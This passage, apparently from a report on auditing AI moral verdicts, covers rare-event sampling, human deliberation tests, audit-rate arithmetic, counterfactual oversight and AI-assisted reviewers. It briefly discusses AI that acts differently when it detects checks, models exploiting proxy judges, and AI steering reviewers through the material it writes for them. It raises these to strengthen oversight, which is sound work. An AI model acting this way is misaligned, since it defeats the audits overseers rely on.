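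*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged. The method pauses partway through many answers, uses signals inside the model to identify those that seem to be heading for the rare event, and devotes more of the budget to them.

These three methods help when a bad answer to a given question is improbable. The slice is different because its questions are rare but bad answers to them are very likely. When the AI is asked about a promise to a dead father, for example, five readings would reveal the bad answer.

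Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do search over questions. They measured how often a model rambles on for an extreme length, and they needed no access to its inner workings. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the procedure ran as follows:

1. They sent 1,000 random prompts and kept the tenth with the longest replies. These replies exceeded 878 tokens (words or pieces of words).
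2. They made small changes to the surviving prompts, kept only versions whose replies stayed above 878 tokens, and again took the longest tenth. The cut-off was now 1,719 tokens.
3. A third round raised it to 8,118.
4. In the fourth set, about a third of the replies reached 20,000 tokens.

Multiplying the shares gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.03%. The estimate took 3,700 prompts, while a random sample of that size would have contained only about one such reply. But the prompts were random strings of tokens, not real questions, and changing the program that generated them shifted some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues say the results do not estimate how common the behavior is in actual use.

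Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply a similar stepwise method to a small model's internal activity. On the events Wu and Hilton studied, the earlier search methods often returned zero for the rarest, while another earlier method tended to overestimate probabilities. The new method was less biased, but its estimates varied more. Which method is better depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. Someone trying to rule out a catastrophe may prefer the method that overestimates.

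### The missing score

All these methods need an automatic way to recognise the bad outcome. Wu and Hilton require a formal yes-or-no property of the output. Reichherzer and colleagues used a fixed program to label failures in the password example, and Jones and colleagues mostly checked for a specific sentence or keyword. Eshra and colleagues need a number that measures how close a harmless reply is to a severe one, such as the reply's length.

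A moral divergence has no keyword that a program could search for, and human reviewers can't easily take the program's place, because the methods depend on detecting differences much smaller than the reviewers' own error rates. To find a question's elicitation probability, for example, someone might have to judge 100 answers to it. If the AI diverges in one of them, reviewers with a 10% false-flag rate would flag about 11. Judging 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions would also take 100,000 readings.

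A partial solution is to have a human panel decide each question once, such as whether the daughter may sell the house, and apply that decision to every answer. An AI judge can usually tell which side an answer takes, so it can then read 100 answers and count how many contradict the panel. The method of Jones and colleagues therefore looks workable for a fixed list of questions with clear panel answers.

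This approach fails when the program keeps inventing new questions, as in the stepwise search, because each question would need its own panel. A search of that kind also needs small changes in the AI's answers to show whether it is getting closer to a problem. Reply length can increase gradually, but an AI that respects promises to the living and dismisses promises to the dead may show no sign of trouble until the father in the story dies.

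### Can a sample support claims about unseen cases?

A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, takes a stricter view of sampling in a 2026 post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. ARC wants to estimate a model's behavior by analysing its internal structure, without ever assuming that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. For example, a low loss (a measure of how badly the model does) on 100 random inputs would not justify concluding that the average loss is low, because training has shaped the model to look good to people and it might have learned to fool them.

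This warning about rare disasters is sound. If one answer in 1,000 does 1,000 times as much harm as a typical bad answer, it may cause most of the total harm, yet a random sample of 100 answers has about a 90% chance of missing it. ARC's example concerns loss, which can be enormous on a single input.

The objection that unread verdicts may differ from the ones people read has less force against a claim about the share of verdicts that diverge, because the usual upper bound relies only on the random draw. Even if someone had arranged the million answers to deceive the reviewers, a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include at least one of 10,000 divergent answers, because nobody could know in advance which answers the reviewers would draw. A sample can therefore support a claim about the average over the stream it came from, but not about a different stream.

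*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior in new models. The researchers took random conversations with an existing model and had a new model write the next reply. AI graders counted the misbehavior in these replies, and the researchers compared the resulting rates with those after release. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, mostly because the simulated setting differed from the real one rather than because of the sampling.

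Even on that scale, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million. The divergence about promises to the dead is far more common, and a random sample of 300,000 moral questions would contain about 120 such verdicts. But graders looking for 20 listed faults would have no reason to notice them.

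### What more sampling cannot fix

Williams and colleagues divide the problem of coverage into two parts: collecting enough cases and recognizing misbehavior in them. More sampling solves only the first. Suppose the reviewers are mostly young people who, like the AI, see no point in keeping promises to the dead, although the wider public disagrees. They might then flag the AI's divergent verdicts on this topic at the same 10% rate as its ordinary ones. Even if they read all 500 cases, they would raise about 50 flags, as they would for any other topic of that size.

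Different reviewers could fix this, because the problem here is that the reviewers disagree with the reference standard. If the panel that sets the standard shares the reviewers' view, the AI's verdicts don't diverge from the standard, and the check is correct to show agreement. Whether the dead are owed anything is then a question for moral argument, and sample size is irrelevant to it.

A larger sample also can't reveal divergences in conversations that are excluded from sampling. Williams and colleagues used only conversations that users had allowed OpenAI to use, and left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Someone asking whether to confess to an affair may well choose a temporary chat, so the questions people are most ashamed of could be the ones reviewers are least likely to see.

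The stream of questions can change as well. If a company built a service for bereaved people on the same AI, questions about promises to the dead might rise from 500 a month to 50,000. The AI's overall divergence rate would then rise from 0.04% to almost 4%, even though the AI itself had not changed. Wu and Hilton give this kind of shift as a reason to care about tiny probabilities, especially when people deliberately look for inputs that make a model fail.

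If an AI behaves differently when it detects that someone is checking it, even a very large sample shows only how it behaves during checks.

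## Can real reviewers test an AI that simulates ideal judges?

An AI can support a moral verdict by predicting that wiser people would endorse it. Real reviewers can test part of that prediction by deliberating for a few hours or days and checking whether they reach the conclusion the AI predicted, but they can't test what it says about judges who know everything or think for centuries.

### The circle

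Suppose the AI says that the mother who read her son's messages did nothing wrong, and 60 of 100 reviewers disagree. A defence of the AI's verdict might run as follows:

1. The AI gives the verdict that the mother did nothing wrong.
2. It predicts that people who knew more about teenagers and had thought for longer would agree.
3. The organisers count this prediction as support for the verdict and conclude that the 60 reviewers haven't thought hard enough.

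The third step would be reasonable if the prediction came from an independent source, but the same model produced both outputs. If it gives too little weight to promises, it will excuse the mother and will probably also predict that reflective people give promises little weight.

The AI's prediction can add little information, as an invented example shows. Suppose real people, after careful deliberation, would endorse 900 of 1,000 verdicts and reject the other 100. The AI predicts endorsement for 99% of the 900, but also for 95% of the 100, because the same mistakes affect both its verdicts and its predictions. It then predicts endorsement 986 times and is right 891 times, or 90.4%. The organisers would have expected 90% without the prediction. If an outside forecaster also predicted endorsement for 99% of the 900, but for only 20% of the 100, the figure would rise to 97.8%.

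Simulating more judges doesn't help much if they share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten different AI judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. By the same formula that corrects for near-duplicate cases, even a thousand such judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. Ten philosophers simulated by a single model could easily have errors correlated at 0.9, which would make them equivalent to 1.1 independent judges.

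A better model or a different kind of model may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models that scored texts against a list of criteria repeated nearly all the confident errors of another type of AI judge. These studies measured errors against known answers or human labels, so they don't show how strongly errors in moral judgment are correlated.

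One argument for trusting simulated judges relies on agreement between AIs. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several AIs in different ways and trusting the moral conclusions on which they converge. Convergence would be good evidence if the AIs had reached it independently. The argument is weaker because AIs that learned from much the same text could converge on a mistake in that text.

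The same essay also points out that people can verify what they would care about in some counterfactual situations, which is a more useful point for spot checks. If the AI predicts what parents would think after a day of discussion, the organisers can arrange that discussion and check the prediction.

### Three human tests

| Test | What people do | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment | Answer blind, within minutes | The AI agrees with people as they are |
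| Deliberation | Hear both sides, discuss for a set time, then answer | The AI can predict where this kind of reflection leads |
| Endorsement | Read the AI's verdict and reasons, then accept or reject them | People find the AI's case acceptable |

People's first judgments cannot test a prediction of what they will think after reflection. The AI may correctly predict that 60% of people will blame the mother at first and that most will excuse her a day later. If it therefore excuses her, a blind check that uses majority rule would correctly record that its verdict differs from first judgments, but would not test its prediction about the later ones.

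The endorsement test is easy to run, but an AI can pass it by being persuasive. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes an experiment in which people rated the moral reasoning of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, slightly above that of an expert ethicist. But Lazar notes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that irrelevant features such as length and style often sway human raters, and that current models can easily justify any side of a problem. People who endorse an AI's argument for one verdict might also have endorsed its argument for the opposite verdict.

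People can also reject an AI's case without considering it. In interviews for *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an experiment on moral decisions, participants who disagreed with the AI tended to assume that its developers hadn't trained it enough. Another participant had thought an act categorically wrong until the AI called the situation ambiguous. Neither reaction is much evidence of how good the AI's reasons were.

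Only the deliberation test bears directly on the second step of the circle.

### Can AI predict what deliberation does?

Political scientists already use deliberative polls to compare people's views before and after reflection. A random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire. The participants then read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question competing experts before answering the questionnaire again.

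*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used a 2017 South Korean panel on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors to test six AI models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers created 498 simulated citizens per model from the survey records of real respondents. The simulated citizens read short summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six for three rounds.

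Among real panel members who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming at the start, 59.3% after the information stage and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. The simulated shares ended between 31% and 49%, so all six models produced a majority against resuming. In two of them, the debate alone moved opinion by 18 points.

The simulated debate also seems to have worked differently from a real one. When the simulated citizens couldn't see one another's contributions, the final shares changed by at most nine points. Much of the shift in opinion therefore didn't come from hearing others. In a separate test, 81 to 93% of the simulated citizens switched sides when they read an opposing argument labelled as their own earlier statement.

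This is a serious failure, but it doesn't show that AI can't forecast deliberation. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning and given each simulated citizen only five facts about a person, and the simulated debates were much thinner than the three-day event. Energy policy also differs from private morality. A model that forecast the panel's final vote directly, without acting out a debate, might do better. All six models correctly named the winning side when the researchers asked them directly, but they may have remembered it, so a fair test needs questions whose answers don't exist yet.

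### A design for the deliberation test

1. The organisers draw cases at random from the contested part of the stream, because on clear cases hardly anyone will change their mind and the predictions would be too easy.
2. They describe the planned deliberation to the AI, including its length and the kind of people taking part. For each case, the AI predicts how far the share answering "wrong" will move.
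3. An outside party stores the predictions, the model version and the exact prompts, and nobody can alter them afterwards.
4. The organisers recruit people at random from the public and record their blind first answers. They then randomly assign some to deliberate and the rest to a control group that only answers again later.
5. The deliberating groups read material by human writers from both sides, talk with a moderator present, and question people who disagree. They don't see the AI's verdict or its prediction.
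6. Everyone answers again in private, and the organisers score the predictions.

The control group is necessary because people change their answers even when nobody gives them a reason to. The organisers subtract the control group's shift from the deliberators' shift. What remains is the effect of deliberation, which they can compare with the prediction:

skill = 1 − Σ (predicted shift − observed shift)² / Σ (observed shift)²

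The sums run over all cases. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the AI did no better than someone who always predicts no change. Suppose deliberation lowers the share who blame the mother by 10 points, and the AI had predicted a drop of 14. In a second case, about a man who owes his brother an apology, the share rises by 2 points, and the AI had predicted a drop of 10. The AI's squared errors are 16 and 144, compared with 100 and 4 for a forecast of no change. The skill score is 1 − 160/104, or about −0.5, so the AI did worse than the no-change forecast. For the Korean reactor panel, a forecast of no change from the first answers would have missed the final share by 2.2 points, while the simulations missed it by 10 to 29.

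Testing 40 cases takes 1,000 person-days, not counting the control group, if 100 people deliberate on each case and each person can cover four cases a day. Even with 100 people per case, the measurement for any one case is rough. Suppose 17 of the 100 people stop blaming the mother and seven start to. The share who blame her falls by 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points if everyone decides independently. If people talk in groups of ten and the changes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the margin grows to about 13 points. The organisers therefore have to judge the AI by its score across many cases.

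Forty cases are also far too few to catch rare failures. If the AI predicted the final majority correctly in all 40, it could still be wrong in up to 7% of contested cases, by the same upper bound that applies to any error-free sample.

### How far does success reach?

Organisers can test how well an AI predicts the results of a day's deliberation by real people. But a simulated ideal judge usually has much more than a day, and it may know all the relevant facts, imagine everyone's experience vividly and never get tired. Nobody can recruit such a person, so accurate predictions of human deliberation support claims about ideal judges only by extrapolation.

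The organisers can better judge how far to extrapolate by repeating the test with an hour, a day and a month of reflection. If the AI's skill does not fall as the time increases, they have some reason to trust it a little beyond a month. If its skill falls steadily, its claims about centuries of thought deserve very little weight. But two AIs could both predict a month of reflection accurately and still disagree about where a thousand years would lead, and no human test could show which was right.

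*Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three large deliberative polls, found that deliberation can bring people together or drive them apart, depending on the issue, the arguments people raise and their initial opinions. Support voiced in the discussion predicted how opinions changed, especially when speakers justified it well. Whoever supplies the arguments can therefore influence the result.

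If the AI writes the reviewers' reading material, it could make its own predictions come true without lying. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, describes an AI that can tell that people's answer to a question will depend on how it presents the question. Asking people what they think then doesn't settle the question, because the AI must first choose how to present it. Carlsmith adds that philosophers don't yet have a well-developed understanding of where legitimate influence ends and manipulation begins.

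*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) provides the best evidence on how AI-supplied arguments compare with human deliberation. In the study, 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six AI models. Most discussed policy proposals that earlier deliberative polls had covered, and a control group discussed travel. The opinions of people who discussed policy tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls, while the control group showed no such pattern.

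Differences between Democrats and Republicans shrank in the original polls but not after the AI chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but didn't test this. The six models influenced people in much the same way, so swapping one model's arguments for another's would be a poor test for steering.

A better test randomly assigns each deliberating group one of three booklets: the first written by people from both sides, the second by the AI, and the third by the AI with instructions to favour the opposite verdict. If the AI's predictions come true only in groups that read the second booklet, it is predicting its own influence rather than what people would conclude on reflection. If the third booklet moves people just as far the other way, the deliberation has mostly measured the booklets' influence.

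### Who is wrong when they disagree?

Suppose that reviewers and the AI still disagree after all this. To ask who is wrong, one has to assume that the question has a right answer, which some philosophers deny. Suppose it does, that there are only two options, that the AI is right 95% of the time and a reviewer 85%, and that their errors are independent. With a for the AI's accuracy and h for the reviewer's,

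chance that the AI is right when they disagree = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

In 10,000 cases, only the AI is right in 1,425 and only the reviewer is right in 425, so the AI is right in 77% of their disagreements. This favours the AI over a single reviewer, but the same assumptions favour the reviewers once more than a few of them vote.

| Reviewers, deciding by majority | Majority is right | AI is right when it disagrees with them |
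|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 77% |
| 3 | 94% | 55% |
| 5 | 97% | 34% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 10% |

If errors were independent, a panel of nine would be right in 90% of its disagreements with the AI. Real panels do worse because people share prejudices and blind spots. The calculation can't justify overruling a panel, because it assumes that errors are independent, and if they were, the panel would be better than the AI.

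Errors that the AI shares with people are harder to notice. Suppose the AI and a single reviewer are both wrong in 3% of cases, instead of the 0.75% that independence implies. They then disagree in 14% of cases rather than 18.5%, and the AI is right in 86% of those disagreements. The AI looks better on the check because it agrees with the reviewer more often and is right in a larger share of disagreements, but there are four times as many cases in which both make the same mistake.

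The larger problem is that a spot check can't confirm the AI's assumed 95% accuracy. It measures only how often the AI and the reviewer disagree, which is 18.5% of the time in the example with independent errors. If the AI were right 85% of the time and the reviewer 95%, they would disagree just as often, but the AI would be right in only 23% of the disputes. The rate would also be 18.5% if one side were never wrong and the other were right 81.5% of the time, so from the rate alone, the AI could be right in all of the disputes or in none. To tell which, the organisers would need a list of correct moral answers, which they don't have.

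Bentham's Bulldog credits the researcher Carl Shulman with a proposal for estimating reliability indirectly. Developers would train AIs to reason by different rules, find out which rules work best on checkable questions such as forecasts and mathematics, and trust the AIs that use those rules on ethics. Readers of the essay on the website of Forethought, a research organisation, objected that the rules that work best on checkable questions may not be right for ethics. Bentham's Bulldog concedes this, and also that careful reflection might only make a person's mistaken starting points consistent with one another. A good forecasting record is a reason to trust an AI's judgment of whether reading a teenager's messages tends to prevent harm, but a much weaker reason to trust its judgment of how much a promise should count.

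Even a correct overall figure could mislead about a particular topic. If the AI were right 95% of the time overall but only 50% of the time about promises to the dead, then on that topic it would be right in just 15% of its disagreements with a reviewer who was right 85% of the time.

### Two cases where the AI may have seen more

Some studies suggest that people, or the standards they write, are sometimes less reliable than the AI. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, the models missed about 19% of the moral content in texts on average, while human annotators missed about 53%. The models also raised more false alarms, at 16% compared with 10%. But these rates depend on an estimate of what moral content was really there, which a statistical model inferred from the annotators' conflicting labels, counting the AI as one more annotator.

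The expert who mostly sided with the AI saw only posts in which it had found much more moral content than people had. The researchers didn't describe a similar review of posts in which people had found more. That could have shown whether the expert tended to favour whichever side found more. In one example, no annotator found moral language in a post asking whether the French president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator", while the AI marked it as concerning harm, fairness and authority. Even if the AI was right that the post raises a moral question, that doesn't show it could answer the question well.

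Zhu and Lazar compared philosophers' and models' rubrics, or lists of relevant points, for 100 dilemmas. Points found only in the models' rubrics were 2.26 times as common as points found only in the philosophers'. Many of the models' extra points were about how to reason, such as separating facts from assumptions or connecting the argument to its conclusion. The models' longer lists were not simply better, because the philosophers more often added general duties and rights that the models had left out.

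The study also found problems with the human standard. The philosophers were supposed to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but 44% of their criteria seemed too specific. Rewriting these raised the models' average score from 71% to 89%, so a low score can reflect a badly written standard. But one AI model proposed the changes, a second reviewed them and a third did the scoring, which makes the comparison partly circular, like using an AI to confirm its own verdict. Even a very small model gained 19 points, which suggests that the new criteria were also much easier to meet. The result would be more convincing if a panel of philosophers approved or rejected each rewrite without knowing its effect on the scores.

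When a spot check finds a disagreement, reviewers should find out what it depends on before deciding who is wrong. If the AI excuses the mother because it believes that secret reading often prevents self-harm, someone can check the evidence. If reviewers condemn her but excuse a father who did the same, they can compare the two cases. Some disagreements will remain because people and the AI weigh trust and safety differently, and further measurement won't resolve those.

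### Is an ideal judge the right standard?

Some philosophers would say that ideal judges can resolve them. In their view, a person should value whatever an idealised version of that person would value after learning the facts and thinking clearly. If that is right, the ideal judge's attitude makes a moral verdict correct, so a correct prediction of that attitude is more than evidence for the verdict.

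This view is attractive because it explains how people can be mistaken about their own values without requiring moral facts that exist independently of anyone's attitudes. A father may demand strict obedience only because he falsely believes it makes children happy. A woman may support a cause mainly to impress her friends, and drop it once she notices this. People already reason this way when they ask what they would think if they weren't so angry.

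The first difficulty is circularity. Someone has to decide which changes make a person wiser rather than just different. The organisers can't define the right process as the one an ideal judge would choose, because they need the process to identify the ideal judge. People's approval of the process afterwards isn't enough either, because successfully brainwashed people would also approve.

A second difficulty is that reflection may not lead to a single verdict. Suppose the daughter who promised her father never to sell his house spends a month thinking about it. She may come to see the promise as sentimental if she starts with philosophers who deny that the dead have interests, or decide that those philosophers miss the point if she starts by talking to her father's old friends. She would end up with the same information either way, but the order in which she got it could change her verdict.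 Different people may also reflect in different ways, as Carlsmith points out, and there may be no objectively correct way to extend moral concepts to new cases.

The third difficulty is that the daughter becomes passive. If she treats her values as something to look up in a hypothetical version of herself, she never decides anything. Even if the AI could prove that she would approve of the sale after a thousand years of thought, she would still have to choose whether to give that hypothetical self any authority over her. She could reasonably refuse if its reasons meant nothing to her.

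The best defence of idealisation is the modest claim that an ideal judge can be a useful adviser even if nobody can define it precisely. Many sensible ways of reflecting may agree on a great deal, though not on everything. It is hard to think of a plausible one that would lead most people to approve of hitting a child for fun. Where the methods agree, their conclusion deserves more weight than a first reaction, and where they differ, the person or the public still has to choose.

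The deliberation test can reflect this modest view by varying how people deliberate. Some groups could start with personal stories and others with principles, or some people could reflect alone and others together. If the AI claims that reflective people would excuse the mother, but only one of four methods leads people to excuse her, the claim is too strong, even if the AI predicted that method's result perfectly.

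### A veto or evidence?

One position is that people should have a veto over the AI's verdicts. If they still reject a verdict after several kinds of deliberation, the AI may not give it as its answer, whatever its simulated judges conclude. One reason for this is that people have to live with the results, and nobody can measure whether the AI's judgment is more accurate than theirs. A veto also protects against an AI that is good at inventing wise-sounding support for its mistakes. But it protects people's mistakes too. Majorities have defended cruel practices for generations, and a veto would have stopped an AI from telling them they were wrong.

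The other position is that persistent disagreement is evidence to weigh. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) defends a general version of this position, mainly with examples such as medical diagnosis. Lange contrasts it with the view that a reliable AI's output should entirely replace the user's own reasons. The argument for replacement is that mixing in a less reliable judgment lowers accuracy. In the example with independent errors, always following the AI would give the right answer 95% of the time, compared with 90% for tossing a coin whenever the AI and the reviewer disagreed.

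Lange replies that replacement leaves people unable to notice when the AI has gone wrong. Lange argues that the AI's output should instead count as one reason among others, often a strong one. A person should hold back or reconsider if the question lies outside the area where the AI has proved reliable, the AI shows signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the person has a reason that the AI has probably not considered.

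The first of these conditions nearly always applies to contested moral questions, because nobody has shown that any AI answers them reliably. Under Lange's approach, an AI therefore has much less authority over the mother's case than over an X-ray. Its record in deliberation tests could justify some trust in its predictions of what people would conclude after reflection, but not in its judgments about whether those conclusions are true.

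The two positions are easier to reconcile if the organisers separate what to believe from what to let the AI do. When they ask whether the mother did wrong, they can treat the disagreement as evidence and keep an open mind. When they decide how the AI should behave, giving people a partial veto seems safer. If people persistently reject a verdict, the AI would not present it as settled and would never act on it without permission, but could still argue for it openly. It might tell the mother that most people who have thought about cases like hers believe she should have kept her promise, and then explain why it disagrees.

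## How do spot checks fit into scalable oversight?

Scalable oversight means using limited human effort to supervise AI work when there is too much of it, or it is too hard, for people to check directly. Spot checks help when there is too much work. People can use them to measure an AI, and the AI can also learn from the reviewed cases what its reviewers would decide about the rest.

### A human in the counterfactual loop

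Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls this arrangement a "human in the counterfactual loop". Each time a system needs a human judgment, it works as follows:

1. The system predicts what a human overseer would decide.
2. It acts on the prediction at once.
3. A random draw sends a small share of cases, such as one in 100,000, to a real overseer.
4. The overseer decides, possibly weeks later, and the system learns from any mistake in its prediction.

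The mother who read her son's messages would get an answer in seconds, based on a prediction of what a panel would conclude after a day of discussion. A real panel would hold that discussion in, say, one case out of every thousand. It could take as long as it needed, because nobody would be waiting for it. Christiano even imagines a whole democracy in the panel's role.

This overseer exists, unlike a simulated ideal judge, so people can find out when the prediction is wrong. Because the cases are drawn at random, people can also learn from the result about the other cases. A system that can't identify which cases will go to the overseer can't predict well on those and badly on the rest. The overseer's own mistakes remain, since a system that perfectly predicts a prejudiced panel will reproduce its prejudice.

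### Why a training case can't be a test case

A reviewed case can both test the predictor and train it, as long as the test comes first. Suppose a panel reviews 1,000 cases and finds that the predictor's recorded predictions were wrong in 50 of them. The 5% error rate is a fair estimate because the predictor made those predictions before being trained on the panel's answers. If the organisers then train it on the 1,000 cases and test it on them again, it may get nearly all of them right just because it has memorised the answers. The second score shows almost nothing about its accuracy on new cases, and the 5% describes the predictor before this training.

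The organisers could hold back 200 of each month's 1,000 cases for testing only. If the new version predicts all 200 correctly, its error rate is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. They could also test on every case first and train on it afterwards. This makes every case available for training, but the test always measures the previous version. If the organisers try 20 versions on the same 200 cases and keep the best, its score will probably be too high, and they would need new cases to measure it fairly.

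A predictor also becomes less reliable when another system is trained to score well with it. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used a small number of expert reviews to build a "proxy" judge, then trained models to score well with it. The expert's scores for the models' work rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred training steps as the models exploited the proxy's mistakes. Collecting fresh reviews and updating the proxy largely solved this. The best methods achieved about 80% of the possible improvement on short stories with up to 20 times fewer expert reviews than direct training. They achieved all of the possible improvement on plans for research experiments with ten times fewer reviews.

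The expert was a stronger AI model standing in for a person, and neither task involved moral judgment. The result still supports the rule that human reviews in the counterfactual loop have to continue after the predictor starts doing well. In some of the tests, Ye and Benton also picked the cases on which the proxy was least consistent or disagreed most with the expert, but this improved the proxy no more than picking cases at random.

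### When is checking a sample enough?

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behavior over a long period counts. That period has to be much longer than the time people need to collect new data and retrain the system. Under this condition, people can rely on correcting the system after it makes mistakes.

In the formal version, the aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that has the right goals, within a fixed multiple of

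ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, k is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. If T grows a hundredfold, from 10,000 to a million, √T grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. The permitted total loss also grows tenfold, so the permitted loss per decision falls to a tenth. But if ρ is enormous, one decision can do more harm than all later improvement can make up for.

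Everyday moral advice roughly meets the low-stakes condition. If an AI wrongly tells a man that he owes his brother no apology, the brothers may stay estranged for a while, but the organisers of the spot checks have time to notice a pattern of such errors and correct it. Some answers don't meet the condition, such as one that excuses violence against a child. Low stakes in each case also don't guarantee safety overall. Christiano warns that things can deteriorate in thousands of small steps if people can't understand what each step does.

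### What a low audit rate costs

Even when the stakes are low, people receive bad answers before a reviewer sees one. Suppose the organisers send each verdict to reviewers with the same probability, the audit rate a. If the AI issues N verdicts and a share p diverge, then

divergent verdicts issued = N × p

divergent verdicts audited = N × p × a

issued for each one audited = (N × p) / (N × p × a) = 1/a

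When reviewers audit 0.1% of an AI's verdicts, the AI issues an average of 1,000 divergent verdicts for each one they see. This average is the same whether 2% or 0.01% of verdicts diverge. There is a 5% chance that the first 3,000 divergent verdicts all escape review.

The divergence rate does determine how long this takes. The table uses a million verdicts a month and assumes that reviewers miss nothing.

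| Divergence rate | Divergent verdicts a month | Average wait until reviewers see one | Further divergent verdicts during a one-week review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 1.5 days | about 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 month | about 230 |
| 0.04% | 400 | 2.5 months | about 90 |

When divergences are common, most of the damage comes from slow reviews and repairs, so a faster response helps more than a larger sample. Most of the damage from rare divergences occurs before an audit samples one. Raising the audit rate from 0.1% to 1% would cut the average number of divergences it takes to sample one from 1,000 to 100, but it would require 10,000 reviews a month instead of 1,000.

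Reviewers' errors delay detection. If reviewers catch 90% of the divergent verdicts they read, the AI issues about 1,110 divergent verdicts for each one caught. If the organisers want three confirmed cases before they act, the AI will have issued about 3,300 by then.

### A single verdict that sets a policy

Suppose a housing office asks the AI whether it is fair to place families ahead of single people on its waiting list, then applies the answer to 50,000 applicants. At an audit rate of 0.1%, there is a 99.9% chance that no reviewer reads that verdict. The office asks only once, so the organisers cannot rely on catching a later verdict. Retraining the AI afterwards would not restore homes that applicants had already lost.

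Reviewers should examine a verdict that affects many people before anyone acts on it. One way to set the chance of review is to multiply a basic rate of 0.1% by the number of people affected. Advice to one person then has a 0.1% chance of review, a rule for 200 pupils has a 20% chance, and anything that affects 1,000 people or more is always reviewed. The organisers can still estimate the overall divergence rate by weighting each reviewed case by the inverse of its chance of review. The chance of review must also depend on possible severity, since a verdict about withdrawing one patient's treatment affects few people but may be irreversible.

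### Can AI help the reviewers?

A policy verdict may come with a long argument that a reviewer can't easily assess alone. One response is to give her an AI assistant, and another is to have AI raters decide some cases and people decide the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested both at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, to see whether people could still improve the result when an AI rater was already more accurate than they were.

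The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini was factually accurate. Labels from high-quality human raters served as the standard. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. The majority answer was its rating, and the share of runs that gave that answer was its confidence.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
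| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 least confident cases | 89.3% |
| The same division, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

Dividing the cases worked because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on hard sentences. On the 280 cases where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues used the same sentences to choose the 62% threshold and to measure the result, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

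They also compared nine kinds of assistance for the hard cases. Only showing raters the AI's search results and quoted evidence, without its reasoning or verdict, significantly raised their individual accuracy. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and was about the same as without help when it was wrong (64.0% versus 61.5%). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were about 85% accurate when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

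In a later round, the same pool of raters had become more practised, and unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences. Evidence no longer helped them, and showing them the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Practice may also explain part of the 91.3% in the table, because people from earlier experiments could take part in the experiment that produced it. Organisers who give reviewers an assistant should keep testing whether it still helps.

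### What changes when the question is moral

A quotation from a reliable source can show whether a sentence is accurate, but not whether the mother did wrong. Jain and colleagues name moral reasoning as an area where there may be no good way to obtain correct labels. Accuracy in a spot check would therefore have to mean agreement with the reference standard. The closest equivalent to evidence-only help would be for an assistant to list the relevant facts and considerations without giving a conclusion. The list would not be fully neutral, because an assistant that gives little weight to promises may leave out the promise.

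Dividing cases by confidence is also riskier, because an AI can be confident in verdicts that most people reject. In the earlier example, people who reviewed all 50,000 doubtful answers would still miss an estimated 1,900 divergences among the confident ones.

An assistant that makes the same error as the AI under review can cause reviewers to miss more divergent verdicts while the check appears to improve. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sampled verdicts diverge and unaided reviewers catch 18. With the assistant's help, they raise fewer false flags, but it also persuades them to drop six correct ones, so they catch only 12. The organisers see fewer disputed flags and a lower divergence rate, and may conclude that both the assistant and the AI are working well.

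An assistant from another company may share the error, since *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that even mixed panels of AI judges did not make independent errors.

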